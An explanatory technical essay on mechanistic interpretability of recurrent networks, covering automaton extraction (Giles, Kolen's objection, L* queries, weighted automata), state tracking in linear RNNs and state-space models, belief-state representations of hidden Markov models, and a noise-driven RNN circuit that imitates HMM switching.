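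A narrower range of text makes the task easier. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) trained an HMM to minimise the KL divergence from a language model's next-token predictions, the measure of fidelity that the 2016 experiments lacked. The language model generated a billion tokens of training text by continuing each of 2,000 prompts from a set of mathematics problems 1,000 times, for 500 tokens each time. The method uses the HMM only for reasoning on those problems, so the researchers let it overfit to them and found that this gave better control of the language model. An HMM might therefore be a useful surrogate for one task even if it fails on text in general, though someone would still have to work out what its states mean.

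*A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) keeps the idea of hidden regimes but drops the assumption that states within a regime are independent draws. It models how a transformer's internal state h changes from sentence to sentence during reasoning:

```
dh = μ(h, Z) dt + B(h, Z) dW
```

Z is the current regime, μ is the average direction of movement, and B scales the random noise dW. The state can drift steadily within a regime, which an HMM with Gaussian emissions cannot represent. A running total could move along its line within a single regime, and a change of regime could represent a change in how the network responds to its input.

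## Can a finite automaton be extracted from a recurrent network?

A Markov chain over a network's states records how often the network moves between clusters, but not which word caused each move. A finite automaton includes the word, because it has a fixed set of states and a rule that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol, which here is a word. It accepts a string if it finishes in an accepting state. A language is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly the strings in it.

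Researchers can usually recover the right automaton from a network that has learned a small regular language well. If the network has learned the language badly, newer methods can find strings that it misclassifies, even when it classifies every test string correctly. Extraction is much harder for networks trained on natural text, and no finite automaton can count without limit or match brackets nested to any depth.

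### Dividing the state space into cells

Take the language of bit strings with an even number of 1s. Its automaton has two states, even and odd, and four transitions: a 0 keeps either state as it is, and a 1 switches it to the other. A network with one unit can do the same job:

```
after a 0:   h_t = σ(  10 (h_(t-1) - 0.5) )
after a 1:   h_t = σ( -10 (h_(t-1) - 0.5) )
```

The network accepts a string if its hidden state h ends below 0.5. In one example, h starts at 0.3 and moves to 0.88, 0.98, 0.01 and 0.99 as the network reads 1011. The values form two clusters, a low one for even counts of 1s and a high one for odd counts.

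Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992), in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked on recovering automata from trained networks. A companion paper, *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, gives a method that comes to this:

1. Divide each unit's range into q equal intervals, so that N units give q^N cells.
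2. Start in the cell that contains the initial state, feed in each symbol and record which cell the network reaches. Repeat this from every new cell.
3. Mark a cell as accepting if the network accepts there.
4. Merge any cells that no further input can tell apart.

With q = 4, the parity network visits three cells:

| Cell | Value first reached | Cell after a 0 | Cell after a 1 | Accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
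| 0.25 to 0.5 (start) | 0.30 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.75 to 1 | yes |
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.12 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.75 to 1 | yes |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.88 | 0.75 to 1 | 0 to 0.25 | no |

The first two rows differ only in name, so the last step merges them, leaving the two-state automaton. Omlin and Giles developed the method further in 1996. Their version takes each cell's transitions from a single sample, which is safe only if nearby states behave alike.

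Giles and colleagues used second-order networks, in which the weights multiply products of a state unit and an input unit:

```
h_(t,i) = σ( Σ_j Σ_k W_ijk h_(t-1,j) x_(t,k) )
```

Each symbol therefore selects its own matrix of weights on the old state, much as it selects a column in an automaton's transition table.

To test the method on an unknown language, the researchers had a program generate a random ten-state automaton and label the first 1,000 bit strings in alphabetical order. Three of their four networks learned the training strings. Different values of q gave different automata, so they chose the smallest one that kept reappearing. It had ten states and matched the original exactly. Most of the other automata had more than 100 states, and no two were the same.

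Giles and colleagues then ran the trained networks on all 65,535 strings of up to 15 bits. Every network made some errors, usually on less than 1% of the strings, but the extracted automaton made none. The automaton is therefore useful for learning the grammar, but it is an incomplete explanation of the network because it does not reproduce the network's errors. Choosing the smallest recurring automaton favours a simple rule over one that matches the network's actual behaviour.

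### Kolen's objection

Kolen, in *Fool's Gold*, argued that the extracted machine may depend on how the observer divides the state space. One of his examples is a number between 0 and 1 that doubles at every step and drops its whole part. Suppose that the output is A below 0.5 and B above it. Two nearly equal starting values then give:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
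| First state | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| Second state | 0.301 | 0.602 | 0.204 | 0.408 | 0.816 | 0.632 | 0.264 | 0.528 |
| Outputs | A, A | B, B | A, A | A, A | B, B | B, B | A, A | A, B |

If one cell contains both starting values, the extracted machine appears to move at random, although the system is deterministic. Smaller cells only delay the problem, because the gap between the values doubles at every step. Kolen also built a network with three state units. In this network, 1,000 states that started within a ball of radius 0.01 had spread far enough by the 17th step to give both outputs.

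His other argument uses a point on a rotating wheel. An observer checks at regular intervals whether the point is to the right or left of a line and writes "r" or "l". Wheels of different speeds produce runs of r's followed by runs of l's, and the lengths of the two runs differ by at most one. No finite automaton can describe all such sequences, because it would need a new state for every possible length. A context-free grammar, the next more powerful kind of description, can describe them. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead, the lengths of three runs must match, and describing the same wheels takes a still more powerful grammar.

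The wheel example is limited evidence about trained networks because the wheel takes no input and the result concerns a collection of wheels with many speeds. One wheel at one speed repeats only a few patterns. The argument about diverging states is more serious, but it applies only where the network pushes nearby states apart. In the parity network, each step near either cluster shrinks a small gap between two states to about 7% of its size, so any sensible division of the states gives the same automaton.

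Some evidence suggests that networks trained on regular languages often end up like this. Manolios and Fanelli (1994), in *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, found that networks can become true finite automata after long enough training, because their dynamics develop attractors. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) cites a 1996 proof by Casey that a network which robustly learns a regular language must organise its states to match the language's automaton. Kolen's objection still holds for networks that have learned the language imperfectly or learned something non-regular.

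Another approach builds the clusters into the training. Das and Mozer assumed that the true state belongs to a finite set and that errors in the weights add noise to it, so their network estimates the nearest clean state as it learns. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* likewise changes the network and its training to make extraction easier. Kolen accepted this approach for someone who wants the automaton and will discard the network. It cannot explain a network already trained in the ordinary way.

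### Learning the automaton from queries

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses the L* algorithm, which Dana Angluin published in 1987, instead of fixing the cells in advance. L* learns a regular language by querying a teacher, which here is the trained network. The teacher must answer whether a given string is in the language and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the automaton is wrong, the teacher must also supply a string that the automaton misclassifies.

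The parity network shows how little L* may need. It accepts the empty string and rejects "1", so these two strings must lead to different states. L* then tries each state's continuations. The network accepts "0" and "11" and rejects "10", which suggests the following transitions:

| State | After a 0 | After a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reached by the empty string (accepts) | same state | other state |
| Reached by "1" (rejects) | same state | other state |

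L* has found the parity automaton after five queries, without using the hidden state. But the result assumes that "0" leads to the same state as the empty string, only because the network accepts both. Equivalence queries, the second kind, have to test such assumptions, but it is impossible to check every string.

Weiss and colleagues test the proposed automaton against a rough one built from the network's hidden states. At first, all the states are in one cell. Suppose the strings u and v take the network into the same cell but take the proposed automaton to different states. Then, for some continuation s, the automaton accepts one of "us" and "vs" and rejects the other. The algorithm runs both strings through the network. If the network and automaton disagree on either string, that string is a counterexample, and L* revises the automaton. If they agree on both, the cell is too coarse, and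 a classifier splits it in two. In the parity network, the empty string and "1" start in the same cell. The network accepts one and rejects the other, so the first split falls between 0.3 and 0.88.

This method answers much of Kolen's objection well. He defined two states as the same only if they give the same outputs for all possible future inputs, and this method splits a cell only after finding an input that gives different outputs. But the method can test only finitely many inputs. Even when the two automata agree, the network may differ from both.

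The method also depends on two measures at the start. Weiss and colleagues make the first split along ten dimensions of the state, which can create about a thousand cells, and supply a few extra strings as possible counterexamples. In an extended version of the paper, *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2022), they left out both measures, and the method then usually accepted L*'s first proposal and produced much less accurate automata.

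#### Results on regular languages

The Tomita grammars are seven small languages of bit strings that researchers have long used to test extraction. Weiss and colleagues recovered all seven from GRUs in under two seconds each. In 2022 they trained 180 LSTMs and GRUs on random automata and allowed 30 seconds for each extraction. The averages are for target automata with ten states and three symbols, and the fidelity figures are for random strings of length 1,000.

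| Network | Units per layer | Network's accuracy | States extracted | Fidelity | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 50 | 0.91 | 67.8 | 0.88 | 31.0 |
| LSTM | 100 | 0.99 | 23.4 | 0.99 | 21.2 |
| LSTM | 500 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 1.00 | 16.3 |
| GRU | 50 | 0.94 | 76.2 | 0.92 | 29.1 |
| GRU | 100 | 1.00 | 23.3 | 1.00 | 13.9 |
| GRU | 500 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 1.00 | 12.0 |

The largest networks gave the smallest automata because they had learned the languages best. If a network is imperfect, its automaton needs extra states to describe the mistakes. Weiss and colleagues' method guarantees that every state in the extracted automaton is justified by some input to the network, so a large automaton is evidence of a complicated network rather than of badly chosen cells.

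The older methods generally did worse on the same networks. Cutting each unit's range in two divides the state space into at least 2^50 cells. After 500 seconds, some of the resulting automata had 100,000 states, but those extracted from the more complex networks had a complete path for almost none of the strings of length 1,000. Clustering the states by k-means worked as well as queries for GRUs trained on the smaller automata, but was less accurate for LSTMs and for the larger automata. Weiss and colleagues could not explain the difference between LSTMs and GRUs.

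#### Errors behind perfect test scores

The search for counterexamples also exposed networks that had not learned the intended language. These three networks had 100 units per layer and classified every string correctly in both the training set and a test set of 2,000 strings:

| Language | Network | Training strings | Wrongly accepted | States in the last automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple email addresses | LSTM | 40,000 | 25.net | 134 |
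| The digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters in between | LSTM | 20,000 | aca11 | 118 |
| Lists without nesting | GRU | 20,000 | a list with no closing bracket | 441 |

L* proposed the correct automaton for the digit language after 9.5 seconds. The method rejected this automaton 85 seconds later, when it found that the network accepted "aca11", which contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5. The method of Giles and colleagues might well have kept it. The 118-state automaton that replaced it agreed with the network on all the training strings and on more than 99.9% of random ones, so it describes the network better, but hardly anyone could read it.

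The method failed on the email network. It extracted a 134-state automaton that did little better than chance at reproducing the network's answers on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what this network had learned.

Even a successful extraction describes the network's behaviour rather than its internal procedure, because L* receives only accept or reject decisions and the cells only help find counterexamples.

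### Automata with weights

A language model outputs probabilities and a sentiment network outputs a score, so accepting or rejecting is not enough. A weighted automaton with n states gives each string a number, using an n by n matrix for each word:

```
f(x_1 x_2 ... x_T) = start · A_(x_1) A_(x_2) ... A_(x_T) · end
```

Here "start" and "end" are vectors with n entries. A hidden Markov model is the special case in which these numbers come from its initial, transition and emission probabilities.

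The weights can also be negative, which lets three numbers handle negation exactly. Let p be 1 in ordinary text, n be 1 just after "not", and s be the sentiment total:

```
good:   p' = p + n    n' = 0    s' = s + p - n
bad:    p' = p + n    n' = 0    s' = s - p + n
not:    p' = n        n' = p    s' = s
```

Starting from (1, 0, 0), "good" gives a total of 1, "not good" gives -1 and "not not good" gives 1. Each update only adds and subtracts the old values, so each word can be written as a matrix. The matrix for "not" swaps p and n and leaves the total unchanged. No ordinary finite automaton could store the total, because it can grow without limit. The example shows what the formalism can represent, but no one has shown that a trained sentiment network cancels double negations in this way.

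A weighted automaton updates its state as a second-order network does with the sigmoid removed. *Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* (2018) proves that, for sequences of discrete symbols, weighted automata and linear second-order networks compute exactly the same functions. A longer version, *Connecting Weighted Automata, Tensor Networks and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* (2020), shows how the linear network extends weighted automata to sequences of continuous vectors. LSTMs and GRUs are not linear, so in general a weighted automaton can only approximate them.

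#### Spectral methods and regression

Spectral methods find the matrices from a table of outputs. Each row is the beginning of a string, each column is an ending, and the entry is the score of the two joined together. For a score that adds 1 for "good" and subtracts 1 for "bad", part of the table is:

| Beginning | + nothing | + good | + bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 1 | -1 |
| good | 1 | 2 | 0 |
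| bad | -1 | 0 | -2 |

Every row is the first row plus a multiple of (1, 1, 1), so the table has rank 2 and the smallest weighted automaton for this score has two states. To approximate a trained network, one can fill the table with the network's outputs, use singular value decomposition to keep the few most important directions, and solve for the automaton's matrices. Keeping more directions gives a larger and usually more faithful automaton.

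The states found this way need not be interpretable. Replacing every A by PAP⁻¹, for any invertible matrix P, and adjusting the start and end vectors to match leaves all the scores unchanged. In the negation example, this could mix p, n and s into three numbers no longer recognisable as a negation switch and a total.

*Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (2019) adapts the query approach to weighted automata with a weighted version of L*. It uses regression to relate the network's states to the automaton's, which helps to check a proposed automaton without testing every string.

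#### Natural language

In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici made an early attempt to extract a state machine from a language-prediction network. Their algorithm does not use the network's weights or layout.

Wei, Zhang and Sun (2022), in *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages*, describe the main difficulties. Query learning scales poorly to natural language. Clustering the states scales better but produces imprecise automata, because most combinations of state and word never occur in the data. With 10 clusters and a vocabulary of 20,000 words, the automaton needs 200,000 rows of transitions. A text of 100,000 words can supply at most half of them, and far fewer in practice, because common words recur.

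Wei and colleagues fill in the missing rows and adjust the matrices to take more account of context. On two natural-language datasets, their automata were more precise than those from earlier methods, although each filled-in row is still a guess about what the network would do.

A follow-up, *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Language Tasks* (2023), uses each word's transition matrix to explain what the network has learned about the word. The matrix describes a word like "not" more naturally than an attribution score does, because it gives the word's effect from every state.

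Dong and colleagues' probabilistic automata had high fidelity on film reviews, but they needed the networks' own states as input and could grow too large to read.

### Counting and nesting

Weiss and colleagues also trained a GRU and an LSTM on strings of letters with balanced brackets, nested up to 11 deep. This language is not regular, because an automaton needs a separate state for each depth. L* produced a series of automata, each correct up to some depth, and each new counterexample usually increased that depth by one. After 400 seconds, the automata for both networks had reached depth 8 and matched the networks on 99.98% of the training strings. With random sampling used to find counterexamples instead, the automata reached only depth 2 for the GRU and 3 for the LSTM, because random strings rarely contain nested brackets that balance.

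Near the end of the GRU's extraction, the method found an unbalanced string that the network accepted, so the network had not learned the unlimited rule either. If a network had learned it, every finite automaton would be wrong beyond some depth. The series of automata would then be more informative than any single one, because a person could see the pattern in the series and guess that the network counts.

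With two kinds of bracket, the pattern is harder to see. The automaton needs a separate state for each sequence of open brackets, and there are 511 such sequences up to depth 8, compared with nine for a single kind. The rule is still short (close the most recent bracket first), but the automaton represents it as separate transitions for each state.

Adding weights to the automaton does not remove this limit. *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* extracts automata from a network trained on a weighted version of balanced brackets, which no weighted automaton can represent exactly. The extracted automata approximated it well, but only up to a certain nesting depth.

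### Can newer recurrent layers follow an automaton?

A network may also be unable to carry out the automaton that a task requires. One example is tracking the order of five objects in a row through a long list of instructions to rearrange them. There are 120 possible orders, so an automaton with 120 states can follow any list, and so can a plain recurrent network. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024), Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved that state-space models such as Mamba cannot do this for lists of every length with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision, assuming a widely believed conjecture about parallel computation. The updates of these models are simple enough to compute in parallel, which makes training fast but limits how much step-by-step work the models can do.

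A linear unit can track parity by multiplying its state by -1 after each 1 and by 1 after each 0. If every multiplier is positive, the state cannot alternate during a long run of 1s, so the update needs a negative multiplier. The erasing term of DeltaNet, I - b k k^T, multiplies the part of the state along the key k (of length 1) by 1 - b, which is never negative for b between 0 and 1. With b = 2, the multiplier is -1 and the term becomes a reflection. For k = (1, -1)/√2, this reflection swaps two coordinates, just as "not" does in the weighted automaton. Any rearrangement can be made from swaps, but moving five objects round in a cycle takes four.

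*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) compared transformers with a version of DeltaNet that allows multipliers down to -1. The models were trained to predict the next token in traces of Python code that rearranged objects. DeltaNet learned the task and generalised reliably even when the traces seldom revealed the current order, while transformers failed even when the traces revealed it often. The code was artificial, so it is unclear how much this ability matters in real programs.

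The same paper identifies a barrier when the changes are random or only partly visible. The network then has to track a belief state, and the division in the HMM forward pass is nonlinear. Without that division, the beliefs shrink with each word. If each word had a probability of one half, the beliefs would sum to about 2 × 10^-53 after 175 words, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero.

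Longer sequences also expose small errors in the weights. If training produces a multiplier of -0.99 instead of -1, 72% of the signal remains after a run of 32 ones, but only 0.6% after a run of 512. *The Automaton Underneath* (2026) trains layers built from reflections on sequences of 32 symbols and tests them on up to 512. It also removes the term that adds each input to the state, so inputs can only select reflections, as in an automaton. The paper's title calls this term a "parasitic attractor" for state tracking.

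*Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) disturbs the states of several recurrent models and measures whether they recover. It reports a consistent split between affine models, whose update multiplies the state by a matrix and adds a vector, and models whose update depends on the state in a more complex way. The split seems to matter because an affine layer multiplies the gap between any two states by the same matrices, wherever the states are. If it shrank small errors along the direction separating "even" from "odd", it would also shrink the difference between even and odd. An affine layer can therefore follow the parity automaton perfectly in exact arithmetic, but it cannot correct an error along that direction. The sigmoid network at the start of this section, by contrast, pulls its state back towards one of two values at every step.

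## What happens inside a recurrent network that imitates a hidden Markov model?

The hidden state of a network trained on the output of an HMM might settle into one region for each HMM state, as the parity network's does for the two states of its automaton. Researchers can check this because they choose the HMM and therefore know its states and probabilities. They can compute what an ideal observer would believe after every symbol and compare that with the network's hidden state. They can't do this with natural text because nobody knows the process that generates it.

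Recurrent networks have learned to imitate HMMs in two tasks. In prediction, the network reads the HMM's output and predicts the next symbol. In generation, it receives only random noise and must turn it into sequences like the HMM's. An HMM is always in one state as it generates text, but a predictor has to track the probability of every state. Trained predictors contain a close copy of these probabilities. Trained generators use a noise-driven cycle whose parts need not match the HMM's states.

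### Belief states in networks that predict

The best predictor of an HMM's output needs only the belief state, which the forward pass computes. Most of these experiments use an HMM called Mess3, which has three states and three letters. Each state persists with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. The new state then emits its own letter with probability 0.85 and each of the others with probability 0.075. Starting from equal odds, the beliefs are:

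| Text so far | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| ab | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| ba | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.05 |

The belief depends on the order of the letters, unlike a running total. Its three numbers add up to 1, so each belief is a point in a triangle. The beliefs for all possible texts form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

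Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for this fractal in a small transformer trained to predict Mess3 (*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, 2024). They recorded the 64 activations in its final layer for every input and used linear regression to predict the belief state from them. The predicted points reproduced the fractal. A regression fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the predicted points all fell at the centre of the triangle, so the regression alone did not produce the fractal.

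Experiments on Mess3 cannot show whether a network represents more than its prediction of the next symbol. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) describes the step from beliefs to next-symbol probabilities as a matrix, and for Mess3 that matrix is invertible. For example, the probability that the next symbol is "a" is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in state A. Any network that predicts well must contain these probabilities, and so it must also contain the beliefs, which can be calculated from them.

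Shai and colleagues used a second process to separate beliefs from next-symbol predictions. It produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ, and repeats. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but the network needs it to predict the third. Distances between the states recovered from the transformer by regression closely matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is perfect), but not distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). The regression succeeded only when it used the activations of all the layers together.

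#### Recurrent predictors

Shai and colleagues take from an earlier theorem that a recurrent network can predict as well as possible only if its state contains all the information from the past that is relevant to the future. The theorem does not guarantee that a linear regression can recover this information, and they cite a hand-built transformer that solves the random-bits task without representing beliefs linearly. The linear form is therefore the surprising part of their result.

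In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) ran the test on plain recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs. Each network had four layers of 64 units and learned to predict sequences of eight symbols. They combined the 256 activations from all four layers and fitted one linear map from these to the belief state, weighting each sequence by its probability. Mess3 has 9,840 sequences of up to eight symbols.

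All three designs represented the beliefs accurately after training, and networks with random weights did not. For the LSTM and a transformer, the researchers also compared the angles between beliefs with the angles between the states that the map recovered:

| Process | R² for the true beliefs | R² for a model that remembers three symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.50–0.88 |
| Bloch Walk | 0.99–1.00 | 0.42–0.56 |
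| Moon | 0.99–1.00 | 0.36 |

The regression was fitted to reproduce the beliefs, so the agreement in angles is not independent evidence. But the comparison in the last column used the same kind of regression and did much worse.

No HMM with a finite number of states can generate Bloch Walk or Moon, but three numbers are enough to predict either process. Each symbol multiplies them by a matrix, as in a weighted automaton, and a division then restores the total probability to 1. Riechers and colleagues call Bloch Walk a quantum process because a single quantum bit could generate it, but the networks are ordinary. An HMM may therefore be the wrong kind of surrogate for explaining a network, even one with a very simple state. The three-symbol model of Bloch Walk has 64 states and still describes the LSTM poorly.

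The networks in these experiments learned one fixed process each, always with the same random seed. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) uses a harder task, in which every sequence comes from a new five-state HMM and begins with a header that gives the HMM's probabilities. Mamba learned the task, and the activations in its final layer formed five clusters, one for each HMM state. An LSTM failed, and the header is a more likely cause than the one Agarwal and colleagues give, that LSTMs cannot update beliefs about a state that changes over time. The LSTMs trained on Mess3 did update such beliefs. Training can build a fixed HMM's probabilities into the weights, but when each sequence has a new HMM, the LSTM has to hold 50 probabilities in its state and multiply its beliefs by them.

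### Does the network use the belief it contains?

A regression can read the belief from directions that the network ignores. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, showed this on the Mess3 transformer that Shai and colleagues had trained. If the activations are described by their principal components, the regression gives each component the weight

```
weight = covariance with the belief / (variance + λ/n)
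```

where n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. Ordinary regression has λ = 0. Suppose that one component has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the belief, and another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Ordinary regression gives them weights of 0.5 and 10, so the nearly constant component dominates. With λ/n = 0.01, the weights are 0.50 and 0.10.

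Emneby and colleagues moved the activations along the directions that each method found, aiming for a particular belief, and compared the transformer's output with the prediction that this belief implies. They also trained a set of directions directly on the results of such interventions. These are the mean squared errors:

| Method | Reading the belief | Steering the output |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.0001 | 0.214 |
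| Regression with a penalty | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Directions trained on interventions | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

Ordinary regression gave the most accurate readout of the belief, but its directions were the worst for steering the network's output, by a factor of about 100. They were almost perpendicular to the directions trained on interventions. The fractal in the original experiment was real, but the directions used to display it did not affect the output.

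Even the successful steering is weak evidence of how the transformer updates its beliefs. Emneby and colleagues changed the activations just before the output, where Mess3 beliefs and next-letter probabilities contain the same information. They therefore showed that they could control the prediction, but not that they could control a belief that shapes later predictions.

A recurrent network would allow a stronger test, because a change to its state affects later steps. After the network reads "a", one could set its state to the point that represents equal odds, then give it "b". By Bayes' rule, the belief in state B should then be 0.85 instead of 0.59, and the predicted probability of another "b" should be 0.67 instead of 0.50. Riechers and colleagues did not intervene on their networks. Their regression discarded the weakest directions, but they chose the cut-off by how accurately the remaining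 directions predicted the belief, the same criterion that gave misleading results in ordinary regression.

Interventions have also worked in pretrained language models given HMM output. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) replaced the part of a model's activations that a belief probe uses, and the output changed as intended. In one HMM it tested, the state changes slowly and each symbol reveals little about it, so a predictor has to combine many symbols. In another, the latest symbol almost identifies the state, and counting pairs of symbols predicts nearly as well as the full belief. The model used different representations in the two cases, so a network may track beliefs only where a simpler rule would fail.

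### Generating sequences from noise

Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, studied generation, with animal behaviour in mind. Neuroscientists often use HMMs to divide behaviour into discrete modes, such as walking and grooming, although activity in the brain changes continuously. The researchers wanted to know how a continuous network could produce random jumps between discrete modes. Their networks have 50, 150 or 200 units and the update

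```
h_t = ReLU( W h_(t-1) + U x_t )
y_t = A h_t
```

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, x_t is fresh Gaussian noise, and y_t contains a score for each of three output symbols. The program samples a symbol from these scores but does not feed it back, so the network never receives symbols as input.

The target HMMs came from three families. The linear chains have two to five states. The state at one end nearly always emits output 1, the state at the other end nearly always emits output 3, and those between emit a mixture. The two-state chain switches with probability 0.05 at each step, so it stays in a state for 20 steps on average. The fully connected HMMs have three states, each of which can move to either of the others, and the cyclic HMMs have four states in a ring.

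The usual training loss would not work here, because a random generator has no correct next output. Torre and colleagues compared whole batches of sequences instead. Suppose the HMM produces 111 and 333, and the network produces 333 and 111. Comparing them in order counts both sequences as wrong, but pairing each with its closest match gives an error of zero. Their loss, the Sinkhorn divergence, uses a smooth version of this pairing that allows training by gradient descent.

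Each of 150 networks was trained on 30,000 sequences, and those that converged were kept. The networks matched the hidden Markov models (HMMs) on how often each output occurred, how often the output changed and which outputs followed which. Their sequences were about as close to the HMM's as two samples from the same HMM are to each other. Networks with more noise inputs did better. The detailed analysis covers networks with 150 units and 100 noise inputs.

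#### One fixed point and a noisy orbit

Without noise, the hidden state of every network analysed moved to a single fixed point, wherever it started. With noise, it moved around a closed orbit, always in the same direction. The noise pushed the state outwards and the recurrent weights pulled it back. In networks imitating linear-chain HMMs, the orbit had two slow regions, each with a different most likely output, connected by fast passages. Networks imitating fully connected and cyclic HMMs had several such orbits, each joining a pair of slow regions. The fixed-point analysis used to explain the sentiment networks helps little here, since the noise keeps the state away from the fixed point.

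The network's equation may account for part of this result. As Torre and colleagues write it, the update has no constant terms, so doubling a state and its input doubles the next state. If a non-zero state were fixed in the absence of noise, every positive multiple of it would be fixed too. The network therefore could not learn an isolated resting point for each HMM state. By the same argument, the size of the orbit should grow with the standard deviation of the noise, but they report linear growth with the variance. Either the measured curve only looks straight or the code includes constants that the equation omits. Training networks with and without constants would show whether a network that could have several resting points still develops an orbit.

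To find out where the jumps begin, the researchers started many short runs from each part of the orbit and counted the steps until the most likely output changed. This took more than eight steps on average in the slow regions and fewer than two in the fast passages. The "kick-zones" between them, where small disturbances grew, had averages from two to eight.

They then started 30 runs from the same point with different noise. Runs that started in a slow region spread out, with some jumping and others staying, while runs that started in a fast passage remained close together. Noise therefore determines when the network jumps but has little effect on the path once the jump has begun.

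### The units that trigger a jump

In the network trained on the two-state HMM, six units, which Torre and colleagues call kick neurons, trigger the jumps. They form two groups of three, one for each direction. In the slow region where a group starts a jump, the summed inputs to its units are strongly negative, so ReLU keeps the units at zero. The sums come close to zero in the kick-zone and become positive during the jump.

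These units are sensitive to noise because their summed inputs are close to zero. A unit with a summed input of -1 stays off whether the noise adds or subtracts 0.5. At -0.2, the same noise gives an output of 0.3 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.15. The noise averages zero, but it raises the average output because ReLU sets negative values to zero.

The recurrent weights connect the kick units to two larger groups, which comprise about 70 units. The signs of the connections are:

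| From | To the same side | To the opposite side |
|---|---|---|
| Kick units to kick units | excite | inhibit |
| Large group to kick units | excite | inhibit |
| Large group to large group | excite | inhibit |

Each large group accumulates noise over many steps. As one group becomes stronger than the other, it reinforces itself, suppresses the other group and brings its three kick units closer to their threshold. When the kick units switch on, they excite one another and move the state to the other slow region. The opposite groups then begin to accumulate noise, which leads to the switch back.

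To test this account, the researchers started the network in each slow region and ran it for 60 steps, with and without an intervention, using identical noise. Silencing the kick units kept the state trapped in its slow region, as did removing the noise that reached these units through the large group. Doubling either the activity of the kick units or their noise supply made the state overshoot the opposite region. As a control, the researchers made the same changes to units outside the noise-accumulating groups, and the network kept switching.

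These interventions provide good evidence for the circuit. Two ways of blocking it stop the jumps, and two ways of strengthening it make them larger. Because the noise was identical, chance differences in it cannot explain these changes. But the control mainly tests the noise pathway. Silencing other sets of three equally active units would show how unusual the kick units are. The researchers found similar connections in the networks trained on the other linear chains and on the fully connected HMM, with three groups of kick units in the fully connected case.

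### Equal outputs and equal mechanisms

The two-state HMM is an accurate surrogate for this network's outputs, but it can wrongly predict the effect of changing the network. For example, the network stops at its fixed point when the noise is switched off. The HMM has nothing that corresponds to the noise level, so it still predicts switching in 5% of steps.

Knowing the network's current slow region is also not enough to predict its next jump. An HMM is as likely to leave a state at the next step when it has just arrived as when it has been there for 50 steps, but the network's chance of jumping depends on the noise it has accumulated and how close it is to the kick-zone. A faithful surrogate would have to divide each slow region into several states.

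This difference could also appear in the outputs. Torre and colleagues describe the switching as quasi-periodic, while stays in the HMM vary widely in length, with a mean of 20 steps and a standard deviation nearly as large. Apart from the rare output 2, a machine that switched after exactly 20 steps would match the two-state HMM on the frequency of each output, the rate of change and the table of successive outputs. The comparison of whole sequences should penalise such a machine, but a histogram of the lengths of stay would check this more directly.

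As the number of HMM states grew from two to five, the networks kept the same orbit and changed how the output weights mapped it to outputs, without adding slow regions. This is less surprising given that the chains with more states also move faster. A middle state in the five-state chain has a 95% chance of moving at every step and lasts 1.06 steps on average, so a slow region would be of no use for it. The result shows that a network can reproduce an HMM's output without a separate region for each state, but a chain of five long-lived states would be a fairer test of whether networks tend to do so.

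Outputs do not uniquely determine the states of an HMM. Splitting a state into two copies with the same emissions, and dividing the incoming probability between them, leaves the probability of every sequence unchanged. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many HMMs generate any given process. If two of them have different numbers of states, testing outputs cannot reveal which number the network represents.

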